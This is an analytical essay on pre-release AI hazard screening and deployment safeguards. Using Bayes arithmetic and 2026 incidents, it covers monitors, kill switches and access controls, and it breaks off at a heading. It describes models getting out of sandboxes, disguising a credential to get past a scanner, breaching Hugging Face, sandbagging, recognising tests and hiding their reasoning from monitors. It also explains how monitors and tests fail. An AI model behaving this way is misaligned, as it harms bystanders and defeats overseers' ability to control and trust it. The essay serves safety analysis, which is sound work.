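# Deployment-side safeguards when pre-deployment hazard screening of AI systems is unreliable

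## Screening, safeguards in use and how they combine

Screening means testing a product or an AI system for hazards before release, to decide whether and how to release it. Meat inspectors, medicines regulators and AI developers all do it, and their tests all miss some of the hazards they are meant to find. Deployment-side safeguards work later, while people are using the product. They usually include access limits, filters, monitoring, human supervision, instructions and withdrawal. Sometimes a developer or regulator knows that the tests are weak but allows the release anyway, relying on these safeguards for safety that screening should have provided. This is called substitution. Whether it works depends on how much the tests miss and how much of what they miss the safeguards catch.

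### Hazards, risks and kinds of safeguard

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A model that can give working instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen is a hazard regardless of who owns it, but the size of the risk depends on who can access the model and what obstacles they face. Screening is meant to detect the hazard, while safeguards in use mostly lower the risk without removing the hazard. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after both have been applied.

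The safeguards fall into three kinds, according to who or what has to act. Restrictions, the first kind, limit who can use a system, what they can use it for, or what it can do. Under vetted access, a developer releases a system only to users whose identity and purpose the developer or a government has checked. A classifier is a separate model that scans inputs or outputs and blocks those it labels harmful. A sandbox prevents an AI agent, a system that acts through tools such as a web browser, from posting to the internet or changing files outside the sandbox.

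Monitoring allows use to go ahead while operators log conversations, look for patterns of misuse, read the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer, and collect incident reports. Operators can then close an account, change the system or withdraw it. User precautions leave the last step to the user, who has to follow the instructions, check the output, or keep watching and take over in time.

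A condition of use (a requirement on who may use a system, for what, or with which precautions) can belong to any of these kinds. For example, "licensed clinicians only" is a restriction if the operator checks licences before opening an account, but a weak user precaution if it appears only in the terms of service.

### Why measures that depend on people rank lowest

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes a standard ordering of workplace protective measures in its *Hierarchy of Controls*, which has five levels. The first, elimination, removes the hazard at its source. The second replaces the hazard with something safer, as when a printer changes from solvent-based to plant-based inks. (CDC also calls this step "substitution", but in a different sense from the one above.) Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from workers. Administrative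 controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or limits on who may enter an area. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

The first three levels rank above the last two because they control exposure without much human interaction, whereas the last two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A respirator, for example, protects only someone who wears it correctly every time. CDC therefore advises employers not to rely on protective equipment alone when other effective options exist. The guidance allows the lower levels while better controls are under development or where those controls cannot reduce exposure to a safe level. The hierarchy is therefore an order of preference, and an employer with nothing better than gloves must still provide them.

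The hierarchy of controls carries over to AI reasonably well. Removing dangerous material from the training data, so that a model never learns the capability, resembles elimination. A classifier that blocks outputs resembles an engineering control. A usage policy is an administrative control, and a user's own checking of the answers resembles personal protective equipment. Human checks have familiar weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues describe how people who supervise an automated system tend to trust it more than they should (automation bias), and how some decisions come too fast for any human to review.

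A technical restriction on an AI system deserves less confidence than its place in the hierarchy suggests, at least when the concern is deliberate misuse. According to CDC, the best engineering controls prevent users from modifying or interfering with them. No one is trying to defeat a ventilation hood, but people do try to get past a classifier by rewording their requests until one gets through.

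### Why the screening of AI systems misses hazards

Bengio and colleagues call the central problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They also judge that reliable testing became harder during 2025, as models more often told tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. This assessment reflects several separate weaknesses, which call for different remedies.

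The most obvious reason screening misses hazards is that a general-purpose system has an open-ended set of uses, and testers can try only some of them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. A few hundred test runs will also usually miss a fault that occurs once in ten thousand. Testers often examine the wrong object, too. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a benchmark tests a model, while the public encounters a system that also includes data sources, other models and the decisions people base on its output. They add that competition rewards quick release over careful testing.

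A second weakness is that test conditions differ from real use even when the test covers the right topic. Many safety tests work like questionnaires. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) discusses an example in which the model is a babysitter and must choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Almost any model can pick the right answer. An agent at work gets no such summary of the choice. It must recognise from a stream of emails, chat messages and files that there is a decision to make, then act through tools over many steps. Inferring an agent's safety from a questionnaire requires assuming that the bare model's answers carry over to the agent built around it, and that behaviour in the tested situations carries over to all others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that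 their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues is more concrete. Language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than models without the tuning, with errors that included unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard benchmarks.

Testers can also fail to bring out capabilities that a model has. By Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's rough definition, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried. Testers see only what their own prompts, tools and computing budget elicit, so a failed attempt may mean that the model cannot do the task or that nobody found a way to make it do so. The second explanation has become more plausible because capability gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing power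 during use. A user with better tools or more patience may get more out of a model than its testers did. Models can also underperform in a way that looks strategic, which researchers call sandbagging. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. These experiments used arranged settings, so they show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

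### Evaluation awareness

The last weakness, evaluation awareness, is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. This recognition is well documented. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Asking a fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08, a small example of the elicitation problem just described.

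These results measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Some of the evidence on whether they do so unasked comes from their internal representations. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined these representations and found signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

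Studies disagree on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, suppressing a model's reasoning about being in a test made covert misbehaviour more frequent, and inserting such reasoning made it less frequent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters are public) in which the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, has results consistent with both findings. Episodes in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced a suspicion of being in a test were unsafe 24% of the time, compared with 39% for other episodes. But suspicion did not appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode the model reasoned that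 it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then concluded that the test probably called for carrying out the dangerous instruction, and did so. The gap between 24% and 39% may also arise because a blatantly dangerous task could both look like a test and prompt a refusal.

A test can still be valid when the model recognises it as a test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If real users set equally extreme tasks, those tasks would cause the same suspicion in real use, so the test would remain representative. An artificial-looking environment is the greater problem because it is present only in the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator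 who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

When a model behaves differently in tests than in use, a safety claim based on the tests can be far off. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the Evaluation Differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts minus its rate in contexts like real use. In their invented example, a test finds scheming (covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend) in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If the test setting suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the differential is −0.20 and the true rate in use is 0.05 + 0.20, or 25%. Running the same test more times would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%. Testers have to measure the two contexts separately and compare them, because a pooled average can hide the difference. In an equal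 mix of runs, a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use gets the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

If a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, that finding holds despite these difficulties. The difficulties affect only the reassuring results, which developers rely on when they decide to release a model.

### What a passed test is worth

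How much reassurance a pass should give follows from Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the prior, the share of systems that carry the hazard before anyone tests them. Let *s* be the sensitivity, the probability that screening flags a hazard that is present, and *c* the specificity, the probability that screening passes a system without the hazard. A hazardous system passes with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that a system which passed is nevertheless hazardous is then

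$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)c}$$

Suppose *p* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.9. These values are illustrative, since testers of frontier AI rarely have measured figures for any of the three quantities. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are hazardous and 900 are harmless, and 810 of the harmless ones pass. The number of hazardous systems that pass depends on sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Hazardous systems that pass | All systems that pass | Chance that a passed system is hazardous | Harm a safeguard must prevent to match sensitivity 0.9 |
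|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 820 | 1.2% | none |
| 0.5 | 50 | 860 | 5.8% | 79% |
| 0.1 | 90 | 900 | 10% | 88% |

At a sensitivity of 0.1, the test flags a tenth of the hazardous systems and a tenth of the harmless ones, so a pass leaves the probability that a system is hazardous at the initial 10%. Sensitivity could in principle fall below 0.1 if hazardous models behaved better under test than harmless ones, and a pass would then slightly raise that probability.

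The last column shows how effective a safeguard must be to make up for less sensitive screening. If a safeguard prevents a share *m* of the harm a hazardous system would otherwise do, the residual risk is proportional to the chance that the system is hazardous times (1 − *m*). For screening with a sensitivity of 0.5 to leave the same residual risk as screening with a sensitivity of 0.9, the safeguard must satisfy 5.8% × (1 − *m*) = 1.2%, which gives an *m* of about 79%. This requirement hardly depends on the prior, which helps because the prior is the hardest number to know. The required *m* is 80% if one system in a hundred is hazardous and 72% if one in two is.

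The real requirement is stricter than 79% for two reasons. First, the calculation assumes that the well-tested system would have had no safeguard. If the developer would have used one anyway, and it prevents half the harm, that reduction can't count toward the 79%, so the safeguards together must prevent about 90%. Second, *m* is a share of harm, which can differ much from a share of incidents. A filter that stops 95 misuses in 100 has an *m* of only 0.5 if the other five would have caused half the damage.

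### When two layers miss the same cases

No single safeguard reaches such figures dependably, so developers stack several, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The usual picture is slices of Swiss cheese, where a later slice covers the holes in an earlier one. Bengio and colleagues define the strategy as multiple layers of independent safeguards, and its effectiveness depends on that independence.

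Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases will both miss 1% of them (0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases, in which case the second layer adds nothing. With a correlation *r* between the misses, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, so even a moderate correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the rate under independence. Testing each layer separately does not reveal this correlated failure, because each still misses 10%. The useful measure is the second layer's miss rate on the harmful cases that the first has let through.

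There are good reasons to expect the failures of AI safeguards to be correlated. A classifier and the model it guards may come from the same developer and learn from similar data, so an odd phrasing that gets past one may get past the other. Even models from different developers may share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways, as Bengio and colleagues note. Attackers also search for inputs that get past every safeguard. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. The figures come from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025, so the current rate may be different, but repeated attempts generally raise the chance of success. If the ten attempts were independent, a defence that stopped 93% of single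 attempts would still let at least one through about half the time.

Correlation between the screening and the safeguard matters even more for substitution. The 79% has to hold for the hazards that got past the tests, and a safeguard's overall success rate may be a poor guide to that. Suppose that screening catches half of the hazards and that a safeguard prevents 85% of the harm across all of them, with the harm spread evenly. If the safeguard prevents all the harm from the half that screening would have caught, it prevents only 70% from the half that screening misses, which is less than the 79% needed. This pattern is likely where one team builds both the tests and the filters from the same list of dangers.

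### Known, suspected and unknown hazards

How well a safeguard can work also depends on how much its designers know about the hazard. When the hazard is already known, as with bacteria on raw poultry, testing can reveal little more about whether the danger exists. The designers can aim the safeguard at a specific mechanism and measure how often it works, which lets them determine *m*.

A suspected hazard is one that tests have neither shown nor ruled out. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models that, as far as their tests could rule out, might help in making biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues recount in the 2025 update that the three companies added stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring as a precaution. This is sensible when the possible harm is very large, but it may burden legitimate users for no benefit, since enforcement against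 suspicious use can also obstruct beneficial research. The safeguards are also hard to evaluate, because if no attack follows, they may have worked or there may have been little to prevent.

Most restrictions can't target an unknown hazard, because nobody can train a classifier to recognise a danger that nobody has thought of. Broad limits still help, such as starting with a small group of users or giving an agent few permissions. Monitoring also helps, though less than one might hope. Auditing a system in use requires a stated criterion, and people may disagree about what it should be. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because the rates of false alarms differed between groups. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across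 groups, which is another standard of fairness. There is even less agreement on how to define AI safety than on how to define fairness. Reports from users can reveal failures that no auditor had specified, but by then the system is in wide use, some of the harm has already happened, and the correction is needed too quickly for full retraining.

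## Failures of OpenAI's long-running model found in monitored use

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that monitoring during limited internal use had found hazardous behavior that the company's existing evaluations had missed. The behavior came from an unreleased general-purpose model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry.

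### What the model did

When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and it sometimes tried to act outside the sandbox.

One example came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI ran the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model found a real improvement to the training method and followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's. The sandbox was supposed to prevent public uploads, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and uploaded the result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

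In another session, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and the scanner no longer recognised it. The model hid none of this from its user, and said in both its comments and its reasoning that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

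OpenAI concludes that checking actions one at a time is not enough for sessions that last hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the full sequence produces a result nobody would have approved. The model's persistence also helps explain why shorter tests missed the problem. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has an independent 1% chance of success, in testing and in use alike. A test that ends after five attempts would expose the weakness about 5% of the time, while a session of 100 attempts would expose it about 63% of the time.

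### The pause and the new safeguards

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. Before restoring access, staff turned the failures they had seen into new adversarial evaluations. They also found that the company's models retained instructions less well over long sessions, so they trained this model to retain them better. As a result, it followed its instructions for longer.

The largest change was a new monitor that checks the whole session as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see the monitor's interventions.

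This makes the user part of the safeguard. Someone who has waited hours for a result has a reason to dismiss an alert, and would be more likely to do so if false alarms were frequent. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has been tuning it since to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI says this does not weaken the safeguards, but any change that makes a monitor raise fewer alerts can also make it miss more real problems, so each new version needs its own test.

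OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access and, in the several weeks before the disclosure, observed no serious circumvention.

### How much the replay test shows

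The replay measured how the second layer performed on cases that the first had let through, which is the right test of whether it can substitute for the first. But OpenAI gives neither the number of cases nor the share caught, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the harm the safeguards prevent. The replays were also inexact, because the model does not repeat the same misbehaviour every time and OpenAI could not reconstruct every environment perfectly.

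The choice of cases probably made the safeguards look more effective than they are. Their designers built the monitor in response to these failures, so a good result on them is weaker evidence that it would catch new kinds of failure. The replay also could not include anything the model did during internal use that both the earlier tests and the people watching missed.

The "low severity" label also deserves some scepticism. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Both cases had minor consequences, but they look more serious given what would have happened had the actions succeeded. A monitor needs to catch such actions whether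 or not they succeed.

The weeks without a reported serious failure after access resumed are harder to interpret without knowing how many sessions they included. If *n* independent sessions pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 such sessions would still be compatible with a rate of 1%. This bound assumes that someone would have noticed a failure.

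The public upload also shows that even a quick response can come too late to contain a leak. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leaked material was a harmless training technique that others welcomed, but closing the page would have come just as late if the result had been dangerous or confidential.

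The case supports limited release under monitoring. A small internal trial revealed a hazard that the tests had missed, apparently with little harm, and OpenAI could suspend access as soon as it understood the problem. But the conditions favoured the safeguards, because the users were employees, OpenAI controlled every copy of the model, and the model was mostly open about what it was doing.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for the pause and the disclosure but doubts that the approach can last. He argues that if a model tends to get around restrictions that block it from finishing a task, catching each attempt does not remove the tendency, and the model keeps getting better at making attempts. He accepts repeated release and correction as a way to find the underlying problem, but objects to using it to patch one symptom after another.

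This worry has a plausible mechanism. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, point out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in use into evaluations, then improve their models against them. If some misbehaviour depends on whether the model expects a monitor to notice, this process removes the misbehaviour that monitors catch and may favour what they miss. OpenAI reports that improvements on its incident-based evaluations did lead to safer behaviour in use. This is evidence against Mowshowitz's pessimism, but it also depends on OpenAI's ability to see unsafe behaviour in use.

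### Tests can also make a model look worse than it is

A study that OpenAI published on 3 November 2026 found the opposite error, with a safety test making models look less safe than they were in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents heed warnings with how they behaved in similar real situations, drawn from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the news site Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The study appears to be the one that OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists as *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*.

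The models also voiced a suspicion of being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If models simply behaved better whenever they recognised a test, they should have performed better in the tests than in the real cases, but they performed worse.

Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that a model can recognise a test but mistake its purpose. When the model correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of runs, compared with 46.1% overall. It succeeded in only 22.8% of runs when it took the test to be about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. A model watching for such instructions may mistake a genuine warning in a file for one of them and ignore it.

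Schoen and Nitishinskaya had described this possibility in March. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work, and they note that this reasoning can be wrong.

A model that recognises a test may therefore appear safer than it is in use if it correctly guesses the desired answer and acts on that guess, or less safe if it guesses wrongly. No fixed correction would solve this, because the gap differed so much between models. If a seventh model heeded warnings in 46% of test runs and its gap fell within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found, its rate in real use could be anything from about 56% to 83%.

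OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to judge whether a new model is likely to be better than the last one, but not to show that it meets a fixed safety threshold. This is a serious limitation because release decisions often concern a threshold.

Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models is a small sample. The explanation also seems incomplete, because the success rate when the model guessed correctly was 15.2 points above the average for all runs, less than half of the largest gap between test and use. Runs with clearer warnings may have been easier both to interpret and to handle well, so the comparison doesn't by itself show that the guess caused the behaviour. OpenAI says, with suitable modesty,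 that its experiments suggest the model's interpretation can help explain the gap.

The awareness rates depend heavily on which conversations researchers count. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. Hsu and Arnesen's real cases were chosen for their resemblance to a safety test, and the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. The earlier work shows more clearly where the habit may come from. During a part of OpenAI's o3 training that included no alignment tasks, the model's voiced awareness of alignment evaluations rose from 2% to 20.6% on a set of such evaluations.

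One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For agents, a separate language model simulates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and records of the original session. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use. It also reports that, for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of 11 comparisons. The simulation also predicted the new rate better than deliberately difficult prompts did in all four comparisons with them.

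These results are encouraging but come from few comparisons. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitated tool responses can let the model detect the simulation, and that newer models are better at spotting them. The method may also be weak on the hardest part of the July case, because past sessions with less persistent models contain few examples of what happens when an agent keeps trying for an hour.

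### Harm before release

The July disclosure concerned a model already in limited use. In the same month, OpenAI models still in testing escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the challenge. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist interviewed for the article, describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat by getting the answers from Hugging Face.

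Conditions of use could not have prevented this, because they apply to customers after release and there were no customers here. Hugging Face was a bystander that had not agreed to take part in a test. Only protections around the test itself could have helped.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet, and they had not tried to escape. One model had been told that it was not on the open internet, but stopped when it recognised that it was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later reported that models in its own tests had created fake identities and tried and failed to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

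These incidents complicate efforts to fix weak screening with harder, more realistic tests. A realistic test gives an agent working tools, long sessions and something like the real internet, which also give it more ways to do damage. Cutting off the tools and internet access makes the test safer but may also make it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested. Some of the hazards screening is meant to find may therefore be unsafe to elicit without strong containment.

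OpenAI has since replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they originally breached Hugging Face. This shows that the recorded activity contained enough warning signs for someone to act in time. Like the earlier replay, this one tested a monitor on an incident its designers already knew about.

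An alert also has to lead to a stop. On 20 September a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and reached the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The same delay in the replayed Hugging Face incident would still have left more than 27 hours before the breach, but it could have been too long in a faster incident.

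OpenAI then built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job needs an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After an order to stop, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The system removes much of the delay that occurred in September, but it acts only after a person or a monitor has decided that the job should stop.

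### OpenAI's staged scheme

On 18 November OpenAI explained how these measures fit together in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The document divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

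During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines on an isolated network. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. Research that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.

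At the internal stage, employees can give a model access to Slack, the company's code and infrastructure, and more of the internet. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports that OpenAI relies more at this stage on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, and watches especially for models that bypass restrictions or send out sensitive data. At the external stage, more people and organisations can use the model. OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

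The scheme turns the steps OpenAI improvised in the July case into a regular procedure. It has led OpenAI to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, according to IT之家.

The main difficulty with OpenAI's approach is that it relies more on alignment as the model gains access in later stages, and alignment is the hardest safeguard to test. Isolation protects well during research, but a model that must do useful work with real tools can't remain isolated. OpenAI's evidence about alignment comes partly from tests that can err in either direction, so monitoring has to make up for those errors. OpenAI also largely makes these judgements itself, although an internal advisory group may review them and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's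 board may oversee them.

### Whether tests and monitors now fail together

AISI calls a system monitorable to the degree that people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, its reasoning text, or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

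Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of that reasoning when told to. In simulations, they also got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes several qualifications. The models left things out of their reasoning under explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures on how often they do so in real use. The sandbox results came from the most weakly protected simulation, and the tests of one model used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

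According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, test results would be weaker evidence, and researchers could be less confident that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning.

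Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra produced roughly half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also better at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, which makes it less readable and the drop in flags harder to interpret. Astra may have behaved better, the monitor may have detected less, or both.

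The number of flags alone can't show whether a model takes fewer harmful actions or the monitor catches a smaller share of them. Suppose an older model takes 100 harmful actions and the monitor catches 90% of them, which gives 90 flags and 10 misses. If its successor takes only 50 and the monitor still catches 90%, there are 45 flags and 5 misses. If the successor takes 100 and the monitor catches only 45%, there are again 45 flags, but 55 misses. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's monitor has lost half its sensitivity.

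Schoen and Nitishinskaya encountered this problem in a test of whether o3 would falsify records. Metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs late in the capability training they studied to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave its reasoning about the test out of the text. In March, the researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

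Researchers can measure a monitor's sensitivity directly only by staging misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitor catches. A model may recognise such a test, and if it is more open in the test than in real work, the monitor will look better than it is. Tests and monitors are not fully independent, because developers use tests to decide how far to trust their monitors and both often rely on the same reasoning text.

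This is good evidence of a shared weakness, but it doesn't show how often the two layers miss the same cases. Test awareness and evasion of monitoring both increased in one model, but they may not occur in the same sessions. Some protections also depend less on what a model writes. Network monitoring tracks where data goes, and OpenAI now uses probes that measure a model's internal activity. According to Mowshowitz, monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though he expects this to change.

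Monitoring can also fail without any concealment by the agent. OpenAI has described an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent misread this as covering security notifications and switched off the alerts, which left a gap in the monitoring.

The July case is therefore useful for later releases mostly as a procedure. The replay result applied only to the monitor at the time and to one model, which had announced its workarounds to the user. A later model that writes down less of its reasoning needs a new measurement, preferably by someone other than its developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a first step towards such outside measurement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine whether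 selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. Neither evaluator has reported yet.

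## Two sets of access conditions for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Monitoring in the OpenAI case had to catch a model's own misbehaviour. When the danger is people misusing a model, a developer can also limit who uses it and what it will answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model to the public with strict filters and to a small group of vetted users with some of those filters lifted. Three days later, it withdrew both versions because of a US government order.

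### Safeguards for a hazard that tests cannot rule out

The reasoning behind this arrangement goes back to the precautionary releases of 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm.

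If safeguards depend on a positive test result, an inconclusive test means release without them. The 2025 decisions reversed this, so that a developer needs a convincing negative result to go without safeguards. A simple comparison of costs shows why that can be reasonable. Let *q* be the probability that the hazard is present given everything the tests found, *H* the harm it would do without safeguards, *m*, as before, the share of that harm the safeguards prevent, and *C* what the safeguards cost. They are worth having when

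$$q > \frac{C}{mH}$$

Safeguards that prevent 80% of a harm 1,000 times as large as their cost are worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 0.125%. Few tests of a frontier model could justify an estimate that low.

Anthropic followed the same reasoning in its system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It found it hard to tell whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it treated the model as if it could. It concluded that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns new weapons that would otherwise require scarce world-class expertise. But it considered this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and added new biology classifiers anyway.

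This kind of precaution still depends on tests, but now mainly on tests of whether the safeguards hold. According to the card, Anthropic may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when it already has the necessary protections in place. That is a sensible use of effort if there is strong evidence that the protections work, but if they fail, they expose a hazard that Anthropic may have examined less closely.

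### How classifiers work and what they cost

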